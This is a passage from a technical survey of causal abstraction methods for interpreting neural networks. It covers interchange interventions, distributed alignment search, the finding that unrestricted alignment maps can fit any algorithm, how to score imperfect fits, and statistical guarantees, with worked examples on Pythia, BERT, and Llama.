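The capped-distance network violates two of the assumptions. The inputs (4, 3) and (5, 4) both give (H₁, H₂) = (1, 0), and Y is never negative. The rival graph with W predicted an output of −1 for one patch, which the network cannot produce, so that graph is still refuted whatever map the analyst uses.

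Language models are less likely to be exceptions. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely keep all texts distinct at every layer. Two different texts could produce the same activations only if some weight had exactly one particular value, which has probability zero. Because there are only countably many pairs of texts, the probability that this happens for any pair is also zero. The proof does not account for rounding in computer arithmetic.

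The main proof needs slightly more than the second assumption provides. If the algorithm has variables in successive layers, patched states must also stay distinct in the next layer, but the assumption covers only states that inputs produce. A layer of ReLU units could map a whole region of patched states to zero. This problem does not arise when all the algorithm's variables are in one layer, as they are in most experiments.

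### Perfect scores for networks that cannot do the task

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one. They used three kinds of map: maps that select individual units, linear maps that preserve lengths and angles, and reversible neural networks, which can compute complicated functions and undo them exactly.

In the hierarchical equality task, a network receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning both contain matching objects or neither does. The test network had three layers of 16 units and answered over 99% of cases correctly. The proposed algorithm computed whether each pair matched and then compared the two results. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that this layer no longer encodes whether each pair matched.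 With reversible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Even a network with random weights scored over 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

For one algorithm, which stored a copy of the first object, every kind of map scored about 50%. On its own training data, the reversible map scored below 55% when trained on 1.28 million interventions, but above 99% when trained on only 1,000. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map was too small to learn the function that the proof describes. The hidden states were all distinct, but in the third layer the states for some inputs with the same two equality values were only about 0.0003 apart, while the states for inputs with different values were at least 0.015 apart.

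The language-model experiments tested Pythia models of four sizes, from 31 to 410 million parameters, on naming the person who receives an object. The algorithm had a single two-valued variable that recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. With random weights, models of all four sizes scored 100% under a reversible map.

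Such a score is possible because the map can change the output of a patched run but not of an unpatched one. Without a patch, translating the activations forward and back changes nothing, so the random network still gives its poor answer. A patch between two different sentences creates a new combination of coordinates, which the map can send to a state that produces the right name. If a network answered all of 1,000 inputs wrongly, the construction could still make 999,000 of the million possible patches come out right, for a score of 99.9%.

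These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. They leave researchers with what the paper calls the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps find variables that the network doesn't have.

### Allowing only linear maps

A linear map cannot reproduce the detour through V. Take (1, 0) as the base, for which H₁ + H₂ is 1. Under any linear map, patching from a source (s₁, s₂) changes that sum by α(s₁ − 1) + βs₂, where α and β depend on the map. The algorithm's answers then require:

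- −α > 0.5, because the source (0, 0) must give "true".
- β > 0.5, because the source (1, 1) must give "true".
- β − α ≤ 0.5, because the source (0, 1) must give "false".

The first two conditions make β − α greater than 1, which contradicts the third.

There is also some reason to expect networks to store variables linearly, since each layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights and can easily use whatever a linear function can extract. In the experiments on Pythia-410M, the scores of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own ability improved, while a reversible map with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

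Restricting the search to linear maps can exclude real variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by encoding each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. They knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a nonlinear map, although some variables need several dimensions.

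It also admits false ones. In *Parasite Features*, published the following year, Sutter and colleagues describe a language model with an extra unit g that is −1 when a sentence's subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The unit has no outgoing weights, so it affects nothing. Another activation, n, determines the verb, which is plural if n is positive. In the test, n is −1 for every sentence.

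Suppose a linear map uses g and n − g as its coordinates. If we patch g from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, g rises from −1 to 1 while n − g stays at 0, so n becomes 1 and the verb becomes plural. The model then appears to use the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", because the map has connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs to one that changes the output.

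A rotation has less freedom because it reads and writes along the same direction. In this example, it can raise n from −1 to at most 0, which is not enough for a plural verb. It would succeed if the difference in g were larger. The paper also proves a version of its theorem for rotations under stricter assumptions.

For linear maps in general, the theorem requires the gap between the two groups of inputs to be large compared with the variation inside each group. The map multiplies the difference it reads by a factor that must be large enough for a patch between groups to change the answer, but small enough for a patch within a group not to. Suppose the groups are at least 2 apart, a shift of 2 always changes the answer, and a shift below 0.4 never does. The factor must then be at least 1, so members of the same group must differ by less than 0.4.

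Sutter and colleagues trained maps that rotate a layer and then apply a linear function to two of its coordinates. In Pythia-1B, they found one that links the subject's gender to whether the verb is singular or plural. In Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, they found one for a "carry the one" variable that rotations alone cannot locate. Patching this variable changed the sum by 10, as it should. But when they deleted the two dimensions the map used, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting two random dimensions. The model therefore seems to carry without them, though other components might compensate.

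A further check is to compare the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the answers. These directions were perpendicular for the carry variable. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, they could be aligned, and each prompt already lay in the region that produces its own answer.

### Penalising complicated maps

In Pythia-410M, simpler maps reached perfect scores as training went on, so a researcher might judge a graph by the simplest map that fits it. The map for V needed a separate destination for every new combination of base and source. That means 999,000 destinations for 1,000 inputs, whereas a rotation of a plane needs one angle for any number of inputs.

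But a short procedure can replace the long table. The map could decode the base input from q and the label from p, run the algorithm on them, and choose an unused state that gives the resulting answer. If the decoder and the algorithm are both simple, the procedure will be short and the penalty small, even though the network doesn't use the algorithm.

Researchers also need a way to weigh accuracy against simplicity. Sutter and colleagues point out that the same problem arose with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. Researchers proposed accounting for how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe it. They never agreed on a principled way to choose between an accurate, complex probe and a simpler, less accurate one.

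### Testing on new inputs

The test sentences for the Pythia models were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, reversible maps no longer worked on Pythia-410M with random weights, so their earlier perfect score there had depended on memorised names. On the trained version, reversible maps still scored 100%, and linear maps did reasonably well.

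Geiger and colleagues center their reply to the theorem on prediction. They compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system can count as running a program if the mapping between them is loose enough. David Chalmers had answered that a program's parts must correspond to parts of the system with the right causal relations. The theorem shows that every network can be mapped to every algorithm even when this requirement is met.

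Geiger and colleagues accept this conclusion for a minimal notion of implementation, because an experimenter can use even a contrived map to control the network. They set a higher standard for explanation, under which an algorithm explains a network's success if it helps predict what the network will do in new cases. For example, if a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, she should also solve it when arrows replace the faces. A contrived map gives no reason to expect the algorithm to help with such predictions.

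This reply works against memorisation, but the carry variable in Llama performed well on additions held out from training. A map that decodes its inputs and runs the algorithm itself would also handle new inputs, as long as its decoder could. Passing the test therefore shows that the map has captured a regularity, but that regularity may be in the map rather than in the network's computation.

### Keeping the computation out of the map

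We could instead require that the network perform all of the algorithm's computation. An example from Geiger and colleagues shows what this rule would exclude. One circuit for the equality task computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then compares the two. Another circuit computes D₁, which equals B₁, and D₂, the final answer, which it works out from all four inputs in one step and then copies to the output.

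The second circuit has no variable for the second pair, but a one-to-one translation can recover B₂, because B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. To set B₁ to 1 in the second circuit, the experimenter fixes D₁ at 1 and replaces the rule for D₂ with one that compares only the last two objects. All the predictions are correct, but most people would deny that this circuit checks the second pair separately, because that check happens in the translation.

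The rule is hard to state exactly. Translating the first circuit into the second requires the same comparison, so which of them "really" computes B₂ depends on which variables we treat as given. In a network we can treat the units as given, but a rule against all arithmetic would forbid even a harmless rotation, which multiplies and adds activations. The rule might also fail to exclude parasite features, because the map from gender to verbs calculates almost nothing but still adds a connection that the network lacks.

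Researchers can apply the idea indirectly by fitting the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If the map scores as well there, the score probably comes from the map rather than from anything the trained network learned. A lower score on the random network is weaker evidence that the trained network implements the graph, since training may just create more directions that a map can connect to it.

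### How many graphs fit one network

Even a researcher who settles on one kind of map may find several graphs that fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks to compute simple Boolean functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found four kinds of ambiguity:

- Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour.
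- One circuit had several interpretations.
- Several algorithms passed the interchange tests on the same network.
- One algorithm matched several different subspaces of the network.

We can count the third kind for the network that computes "x₁ and x₂", with no limit on the map. Suppose the algorithm has one variable V with two values, and its output depends on V and the inputs. There are seven ways to split the four possible inputs into two nonempty groups, with one group for each value of V. For each input, the output must be correct when V has the value that input normally gives it, but can be either "true" or "false" when V has the other value. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 rules for the output, and so 7 × 16 = 112 algorithms. Each has its own map under which it fits the network perfectly.

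Linear maps exclude many of these. When V records whether the inputs differ, none of the 15 rules in which V affects the answer has a linear map. But some algorithms that aren't sensible still have a linear map. Let V be 1 only on the input (0, 1), and let the answer be "true" if x₁ is 1 and either x₂ or V is 1. A linear patch that adds 0.4 times the change in x₂ − x₁ to the sum H₁ + H₂ matches this algorithm for all 16 combinations of base and source. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, x₂ − x₁ rises from −1 to 1, so the sum becomes 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and the answer is "true".

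The fourth kind of ambiguity can arise even when the network uses an ordinary algorithm. If a layer copies its input forward unchanged, any variable in that input has at least two possible locations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where in the network a high-level variable is.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that evidence identifies a class of explanations that the experiments cannot tell apart. They compare a network to two iron filings that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet, because only one is magnetised. A researcher who reports an algorithm should therefore also report which interventions could have ruled it out.

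### Less detail or a different claim

Some graphs that fit a network differ only in their level of detail. In the capped-distance network, the graph with D and the graph with the coarser C are both exact and give the same output for every patch of the cell (H₁, H₂).

The gap graph and the compare-and-select graph of the maximum network predict different outputs for the same direct patch of the pair (H₁, H₂), so they cannot both be right. More generally, once the analyst has fixed the map and the edits, two exact graphs must predict the same output for the same edit, because each must match the network.

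Two exact graphs with different maps can give different outputs for the same patch without conflicting, because the maps turn that patch into different edits to the network. For example, one algorithm for "x₁ and x₂" can use V as a copy of x₁, while another uses V to record whether the inputs differ. Patching V from (0, 0) into (1, 0) gives "false" in the first algorithm and "true" in the second, but the first patch sets the hidden units to (0, 0) and the second sets them to (2, 1). Agreement under interventions can't settle which edit should count as setting one of the network's own variables.

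### When two interpretations are equivalent

Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if exactly the same networks implement them, so descriptions with different wording or equations can count as the same interpretation. Which interpretations are equivalent also depends on which maps are allowed. If every map is allowed, all algorithms for a task have the same implementations, apart from differences in the size of network they need, and the definition would make them all equivalent. Sun and Toneva tie each interpretation to a chosen level of abstraction because they found that omitting it gives pathological results.

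Nobody can list every implementation, so the test compares two networks without identifying the algorithm that either one uses. It creates variants of each network by altering components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. The score is near 1 if neither is consistently closer, and 0 if the network's own variant is always closer.

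To calibrate the test, Sun and Toneva wrote six transformers by hand that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and two count them. With 100 variants of each, the average score was 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The test distinguished all six methods and also detected the broader similarity among the sorters.

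They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of naming the recipient, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. The average scores within the families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between them was 0.13. Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B counted as equivalent, so a researcher might interpret the small model and apply the result to the large one. But the test doesn't avoid the dilemma, because it measures similarity up to a linear transformation. Researchers also have to know the circuit in advance to tell which components are safe to alter.

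### Graphs that hold only on some inputs

The choice of inputs creates another kind of ambiguity. In the puzzle about two inputs that are always equal, a causal chain starting from the irrelevant input X₂ passed every test on (0, 0) and (1, 1) but failed once the inputs differed.

No finite set of tests can rule out this kind of failure by itself. Suppose a graph is exact on inputs 1 to 100. Someone could build another network whose internal behavior and output are identical on those inputs, but which adds 1 to its output on input 101. The graph fits both networks equally well on the first 100 inputs, so a prediction about input 101 requires an assumption about what else the network might do. Researchers studying a real network can examine its weights or try the new input.

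Geiger and colleagues would reply to the puzzle that the chain is a legitimate implementation on (0, 0) and (1, 1) but a poor explanation for anyone who wants to predict other cases. They write that it would be hard to ask for more if we cared only about one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time.

We can apply a stricter test to a neural network, because an experimenter can set X₁ and X₂ separately even if they never differ in the data. Changing X₁ alone changes the output, and changing X₂ alone does not. These extra interventions identify X₁ as the cause without requiring the graph to cover every possible input.

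A graph with a narrow range can still describe the mechanism correctly within that range. In the capped-distance network, for example, the circuit through H₁ fails on (6, 1), but within its range it correctly includes H₁ as the unit that carries the distance. The chain from X₂ misdescribes the mechanism even on the two inputs where all its predictions are right, because X₂ carries nothing there.

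## How nearly proposed algorithms fit trained networks

An exact transformation allows no exceptions, so one failed patch rules out a graph for a given map and list of edits. Geiger and colleagues, who introduced the main method for finding such maps in 2023, thought a graph was unlikely to fit perfectly when a network is trained on a complex task. Researchers therefore report how closely a graph fits. The same network and graph can score 90% or 0%, depending on several choices the researcher makes.

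### Scoring an imperfect fit

An approximate transformation, as Geiger and colleagues define it, measures how far apart the two sides of the equation for an exact transformation are. The analyst chooses:

- a distance d between two high-level states
- a probability distribution P over the allowed interventions
- a statistic S, such as the average or the maximum, that turns many distances into one number.

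Write L(i) for the state of the network under intervention i, and H(j) for the state of the high-level model under intervention j. The score is

S[d(τ(L(i)), H(ω(i)))], with i drawn from P.

The high-level model is an approximate transformation if the score is within a chosen cutoff.

In one of their examples, the low-level model adds any two whole numbers, the high-level model adds only multiples of ten, and τ rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 12 and 25, the sum is 37, which rounds to 30, and the high-level model also gives 10 + 20 = 30. For 17 and 25, the sum is 42, which rounds to 40, but the high-level model still gives 30. The models differ by 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they do for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, and agree otherwise. The average error is therefore 4.5, the maximum error is 10, and the models agree 55% of the time. If the experimenter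 tries only numbers that end in 0 to 4, the fit is perfect on all three measures.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the usual score for neural networks. It uses interchange interventions, checks only whether the two models give the same output, and takes the average:

IIA = E[1(output of τ(L(i)) = output of H(ω(i)))], with i drawn from P.

Here 1(…) is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over P. If the base and source are always the same input, nothing changes in either model, so the score only measures how often they agree on ordinary inputs.

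The choice of P is easy to overlook. The hierarchical equality task with three possible shapes has 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 ways to patch either intermediate variable alone and 81³ = 531,441 ways to patch both from separate sources. An experimenter who drew uniformly from all of these would patch both variables together about 98% of the time and rarely test either one alone.

A high average can also hide a variable that always fails. Suppose an experimenter runs 1,000 patches on a graph with three variables.

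| Variable patched | Patches | Matching outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 450 | 100% |
| B | 450 | 450 | 100% |
| C | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

If the experimenter had patched each variable equally often, the score would have been 67%. The worst variable's score is 0% either way. The experimenter can easily repair this graph by dropping C, which leaves a graph that passes every patch to A and B. If every variable had failed 10% of the time, dropping one would not have helped.

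Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed using the largest distance over all interventions instead of the average. If each distance is just a match or a mismatch, the maximum shows only whether any patch failed, so it is more informative with graded distances like the one in the addition example.

Near fits also weaken when an analyst simplifies in steps, because the mismatches from each step can add up. If one graph matches the network on 90% of a set of patches, and a second graph matches the first on 90% of that set, the second may match the network on only 80%.

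### Distributed alignment search

To compute any of these scores, the researcher needs to know which activations stand for which variable. Distributed alignment search learns this by gradient descent:

1. The researcher chooses a high-level model, a layer of the network, and a number of dimensions k for each variable.
2. For a base input and a source input, the researcher performs the interchange in the high-level model and records its output as the target.
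3. The procedure makes the matching distributed interchange intervention on the network, using a rotation matrix R and copying k of the rotated coordinates.
4. Gradient descent adjusts R to bring the network's output closer to the target. The weights of the network and the high-level model stay fixed.
5. After many such pairs, the researcher measures IIA with the learned R.

Step 3 works as in the example with two hidden units rotated by 20 degrees, except that the procedure has to find the angle. Earlier methods tried one group of units after another and could not find variables spread across overlapping groups. Researchers still choose the layer and k by trial and error.

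The targets in step 2 come from the hypothesis under test, so the search adjusts R to make the hypothesis look as true as possible. Rotations limit how far the search can do this, but more flexible maps can reach perfect scores even on random networks.

### The first results

The 2023 paper tested the method on a small three-layer network trained on hierarchical equality. The scores below are for 16 units per layer and the largest subspaces the paper tried at that size. Guessing gives about 0.50.

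| Proposed intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

For the first row, the best score from groups of individual units was 0.73. Geiger and colleagues then searched the subspace for "the first pair matches" for the identity of the first object. The score was 0.51, so the subspace seems to encode the relation but not the objects. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the same data that trained the rotation, so they are probably somewhat high.

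The second test used BERT, a language model from 2018, which the researchers had trained further to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and some contain "not", which reverses the answer. The high-level model has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for negation. The alignment scored 1.00 at layer 9 with 256 dimensions for each variable, while the nearest alignment to individual units scored 0.51.

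A further search split the subspace for "the first word implies the second" almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98, into parts for the identities of the two words. BERT had apparently stored both words at this layer and compared them later. The graph still predicted the effects of patches correctly, because all word pairs in the same relation affected the answer in the same way. But a perfect score did not mean that BERT had already worked out the relation at the layer where the researchers located it.

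### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. The model does this even though it stores the months in a circle and could move six steps around it instead.

They ran alignment search separately on questions about months, weekdays and hours, and on plain addition. In each task they looked for the starting item, the number of steps and the answer at the last position of the prompt. Just before the MLP in layer 18, the starting item and the number of steps both scored above 95% in the three cyclic tasks. Just after it, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and the score for the answer rose to 100%. These results show where the model combines its two inputs, but they don't distinguish between the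 algorithms, because both have the same three variables.

Patching between tasks can test whether a model represents their answers in the same way. Feucht and colleagues took the answer subspace from a run on "6+8=" and patched it into questions about months, where the sum, 14, corresponds to February. At layer 18, the predicted answer appeared at least 40% of the time in all three cyclic tasks. For months, it appeared about as often as the unpatched model answers correctly. They also patched the subspace from "six months after August" into addition prompts. This produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never made the name of a month more likely. The source of the extra 100 is uncertain, but the model may not need to represent the hundreds digit in the cyclic tasks because their sums are small.

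Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but they produced different numbers when patched into the addition prompts. Patches within the months task could hardly have revealed this difference, because both sums give the same month there and an analyst may merge them. The patches into addition prompts also explained some of the model's mistakes. The model does poorly on questions like "twenty months after October", but in 63% of patches from month questions it got wrong, the addition prompt gave the correct sum. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

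An accuracy of 40% or 60% is strong evidence here because there is no reason to expect a 14 at all under the rival algorithm, though it would be poor for a graph presented as exact. Feucht and colleagues also traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. These neurons form groups with periods suited to decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 7, 12 or 24. When they steered the sum along directions with these periods, they had to scale the values up tenfold, so the account of how the model represents the sum is less complete than that of the order of its steps.

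### Sorting inputs by where a hypothesis holds

A single score over all inputs can hide the fact that a graph fits some of them exactly. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for such inputs by linking two examples if patching between them in both directions gave the output the graph predicted. Among 1,000 examples, it searched for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. One failed patch can disqualify such a group, so Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, accept groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

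The first test of this method used a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each part is true half the time. A search for a site that carries the final answer found an early one in layer 7, which scored 0.78. Sorting the inputs separated those where "o₁ and o₂" was false from those where it was true. When "o₁ and o₂" is false, the answer equals o₃, so a site that carries only o₃ can be mistaken for one that carries the answer.

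We can check this explanation against the score. If the site carries exactly o₃, a patched run combines the source's o₃ with the base's "o₁ and o₂", but the hypothesis predicts the source's whole answer.

| Value of "o₁ and o₂" in base and source | Share of pairs | Matching outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 62.5% | 100% |
| Different | 37.5% | 50% |
| All pairs | 100% | 81% |

The observed 0.78 is close to 0.81, so a result that looked like partial success for one hypothesis is roughly what a different hypothesis would produce if it succeeded completely.

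The second group also scored well, but its patches could not have failed, because "o₁ and o₂" is true there and makes the answer true whatever a patch does to o₃. Li and colleagues then treated "o₁ and o₂" as a variable of its own, found it at a later position, and repeated the procedure to separate o₁. They concluded that the network computes the formula as written and not the equivalent "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)".

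Their second test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct and prompts that list ten people filling containers, followed by a question about one of the people. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer using that person's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were linked. The hypothesis held mainly for the first three positions and the last, and failed for the six in between. If all positions were equally common, pairs within those four positions would make up 16% of the total, and pairs that share one of the other six would add 6%, for a total of 22%, close to the 24% found.

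A classifier using only the position selected new inputs on which the hypothesis scored 90%. One using features from a sparse autoencoder selected inputs on which the hypothesis scored 98%, so something besides position affects where the hypothesis holds.

The third test shows how sorting can mislead. Li and colleagues looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that represents the language spoken in a city, separately from its country, continent and time zone. The subspace they found scored only 14.3% on new examples. Sorting produced groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with scores of about 98%. But a patch between two English-speaking cities replaces English with English, so even a subspace with no effect would pass. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general.

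### Several algorithms in one network

If different hypotheses hold on different inputs, an analyst can combine them. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and asked what each layer had computed. Up to layer 4, alignment search could find each number separately; by layer 11, it could find only the total. In the layers between, no partial sum fitted every input, though "first plus second" fitted better than the other pairs. The model reads from left to right, so when it processes the second number it can use the first but doesn't yet have access to the third.

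Their combined graph assigns each input to one of several simple graphs. For instance, it might add the first two numbers first on some inputs and the last two first on others. Inputs that fit none of these go to a trivial graph that computes the total in one step. The trivial graph scored 100% at every layer but explains nothing, so Pîslar and colleagues report both the IIA and the share of inputs assigned to a graph that specifies intermediate steps, which they call the strength of the hypothesis.

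A second task used 64 logical expressions. At a required interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, single graphs covered at most about half of the inputs, while one combination of graphs covered 75% and another covered 88%. When the required IIA was only 80%, the single graphs and the combinations all covered every input.

The 100% is weaker evidence than it appears, because the algorithm assigns inputs to each graph based on which patches succeed, and then compares only inputs assigned to the same graph. If 48 of the 64 inputs fell into two groups of 24, the comparisons would cover 1,152 of the 4,096 possible patches, or 28%. Patches between the two groups would not count for or against the hypothesis. A combination of graphs is more convincing if a simple rule, like the one based on positions in the Gemma test, predicts which graph applies to a new input.

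### Learning a graph without a hypothesis

In all of these tests, someone had to propose the algorithm first. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* instead describes a method that learns a graph from measurements of the low-level model alone. The method assumes that the low-level variables affect one another through a small number of hidden factors. For example, one factor might depend on units a and b and affect y₁ and y₂, while another depends on b and c and affects y₂ and y₃.

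| Unit | Affects y₁ | Affects y₂ | Affects y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | Yes | No |
| b | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| c | No | Yes | Yes |

Unit a feeds only the first factor, so its row shows exactly what that factor affects. Such a unit is called an anchor. Unit b feeds both factors, and its row combines the rows of a and c. Similarly, y₁ and y₃ are anchors on the receiving side.

The paper proves four results:

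- The model with only the factors as variables is a uniform transformation of the model with only the units.
- If every factor has an anchor on both sides, the wiring between units determines the factors uniquely, apart from their order.
- If every factor is a weighted sum of its units plus a constant, and has an anchor on the receiving side, the units' equations determine its values up to a change of scale and a shift.
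- If the learned equations never magnify differences without limit, the average error of the learned graph has a bound that shrinks linearly as the training objective improves.

The factors don't need separate cells (b belongs to both), so the method covers some graphs that constructive abstraction excludes. But fixing a unit usually counts as changing a factor's equation rather than setting the factor to a value.

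In simulations where the theory allows perfect recovery up to scale and shift, the correlation between learned and true factors averaged 0.83 over 13 set-ups. It averaged 0.63 when all the equations were nonlinear, a case with weaker theoretical guarantees.

These guarantees are harder to apply to a neural network. Recovering the wiring from data requires statistical faithfulness, which deterministic networks often violate. Reading the wiring directly from the network avoids that requirement, but in a fully connected layer every unit affects every unit in the next layer, so all the rows are the same and the method finds only one factor, which stands for the whole layer. Finding more factors requires treating weak connections as absent, which makes the graph only approximate.

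### Whether the scores detect wrong graphs

Nobody knows the correct graph for a trained network, so it is hard to tell whether a score is any good. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested over thirty measures on ten systems whose correct high-level description is known. The systems included a gas, a logic circuit, a simulated microprocessor and a transformer whose weights came from a compiled program. For each system, they also made incorrect versions by altering the model, the map or the conditions.

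Measures based on matching observations or on finding information in the system's state did not reliably separate correct descriptions from incorrect ones. Some, but not all, measures based on interventions did much better. In six further experiments, each with one subtle error, IIA detected only two of the errors.

One weakness of IIA is that it compares only outputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) makes the same criticism, that the score ignores the high-level model's variables, equations and graph. Suppose the capped-distance graph with D also includes a variable for whether the cap applies. The analyst reads this variable from whether K is positive, but gives it the wrong equation, "D is greater than 4". On the input (6, 3), K is 1, so the cap applies, but the equation gives "no". If the equation for Y doesn't use this variable, both models still output 2, and patching D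 will never reveal the mistake.

Méloux and colleagues propose a different score, the Causal Abstraction Error. It averages the distance between the two models over any high-level variables the analyst chooses, and it allows interventions on several variables at once. It also overwrites the low-level variables that the graph leaves out with random values, and counts any resulting change as an error. This score detected all six errors, but missed two without the random overwriting.

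The overwriting tests for more than an exact transformation requires. The graph with D leaves out K and is exact for every edit it covers, but overwriting K changes Y, so the Causal Abstraction Error would penalize the graph. Omitting a variable can mean that it has no influence, or only that the graph does not cover edits to it, but the score always assumes that an omitted variable has no influence. In one of the six experiments, the overwriting also raised the error of the correct description, which made it harder to distinguish from the incorrect one.

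Méloux and colleagues also warn that their score evaluates a given map and cannot by itself rule out a contrived one.

### How many patches a claim needs

For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to separate the correct description from the incorrect one, but rare errors need more. If a graph is wrong on a fraction p of interventions, the chance of missing the error in n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/p tests when p is small, so an error that appears once in 1,000 interventions takes about 3,000 tests. Méloux and colleagues confirmed the trend with compiled transformers that rank the items in a list. The incorrect graph they tested failed only when the first item was the smallest, and the number of tests needed grew in proportion to the length of the list.

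Researchers usually report a score without its uncertainty, and they often check the score while tests are still running. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals both for a final score and for one monitored during testing. The researcher must first specify the distributions of inputs and interventions that the claim covers. If the number of random tests, n, is fixed in advance, the true score lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the measured score with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, this margin is 4.3 percentage points, so a measured score of 90% has an interval of about 86% to 94%.

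That interval is no longer valid if the researcher checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good. An interval that stays valid whenever the researcher stops has to be wider. Asiaee's simplest version spreads the 5% risk of error over all possible stopping times, and gives 9.5 points after 1,000 tests. A second version narrows faster when the results vary little. In his experiments, it reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

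Researchers may also want to concentrate on patches that seem likely to fail. An ordinary average would then exaggerate the failure rate, so Asiaee weights each result by the patch's probability under the declared distribution divided by its probability under the researcher's sampling. Suppose one kind of patch makes up 1% of the declared distribution and always fails, while all others succeed. If the researcher draws half of 1,000 tests from the declared distribution and half from this kind alone, about 505 fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is still 1%.

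The guarantee covers only the declared distribution. Asiaee's interventions swap a random selection of high-level variables between two runs, and he notes that swapping each variable with probability 0.1 tests a weaker claim than swapping each with probability 0.5. His intervals also do not correct for fitting a map to the same patches used to score it, as happened in the first results from alignment search.

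### What a score of 90% shows

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an analysis that succeeds on 70% of patches is mostly right or completely misleading. The success rate alone isn't enough to tell, even at 90%, because very different situations can produce the same rate.

| What happens when the researcher patches the network | What follows for the graph |
|---|---|
| One variable receives a tenth of the patches and always fails | The graph without that variable may be exact |
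| Patches fail whenever the base or source is among 5% of the inputs | The graph may be exact for the other 95% |
| The patched site has no effect, and the graph predicts a change for only a tenth of the patches | The score is no evidence for the graph |
| Every kind of patch fails a tenth of the time | Some distinction is missing, but the failures don't show which |

In the second row, both inputs come from the good 95% in about 90% of patches (0.95 × 0.95). The third row shows the problem with the English-speaking cities, which a researcher can detect by scoring the patches that should change the output separately from those that shouldn't.

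If the failures are repeatable, a score of 90% proves that this graph, with this map and this list of edits, is not an exact transformation of the network. It doesn't rule out other candidates, because a different rotation might remove the failures, as might splitting one value of a variable into two or adding an arrow. Some exact graph always exists, so the open question is whether a small one does.

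A score of 100% on sampled patches doesn't rule out failures on others. If 3,000 random patches all succeed, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would fail, but only for patches drawn in the same way. A perfect score also may not identify the variables. In the BERT result, a graph that stores a relation between two words scored 100%, and one that stores the words themselves scored almost 100%. To choose between such graphs, a researcher has to find patches for which they predict different outputs. The addition prompts provided such patches for the months.

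## What circuit discovery shows about backups and missing links

Circuit discovery starts from the network's own components and removes those that a behavior doesn't seem to need, whereas distributed alignment search looks in the activations for a proposed algorithm. Circuit discovery doesn't use an alignment map, so a contrived map can't produce a false match, but it can leave out parts that matter.

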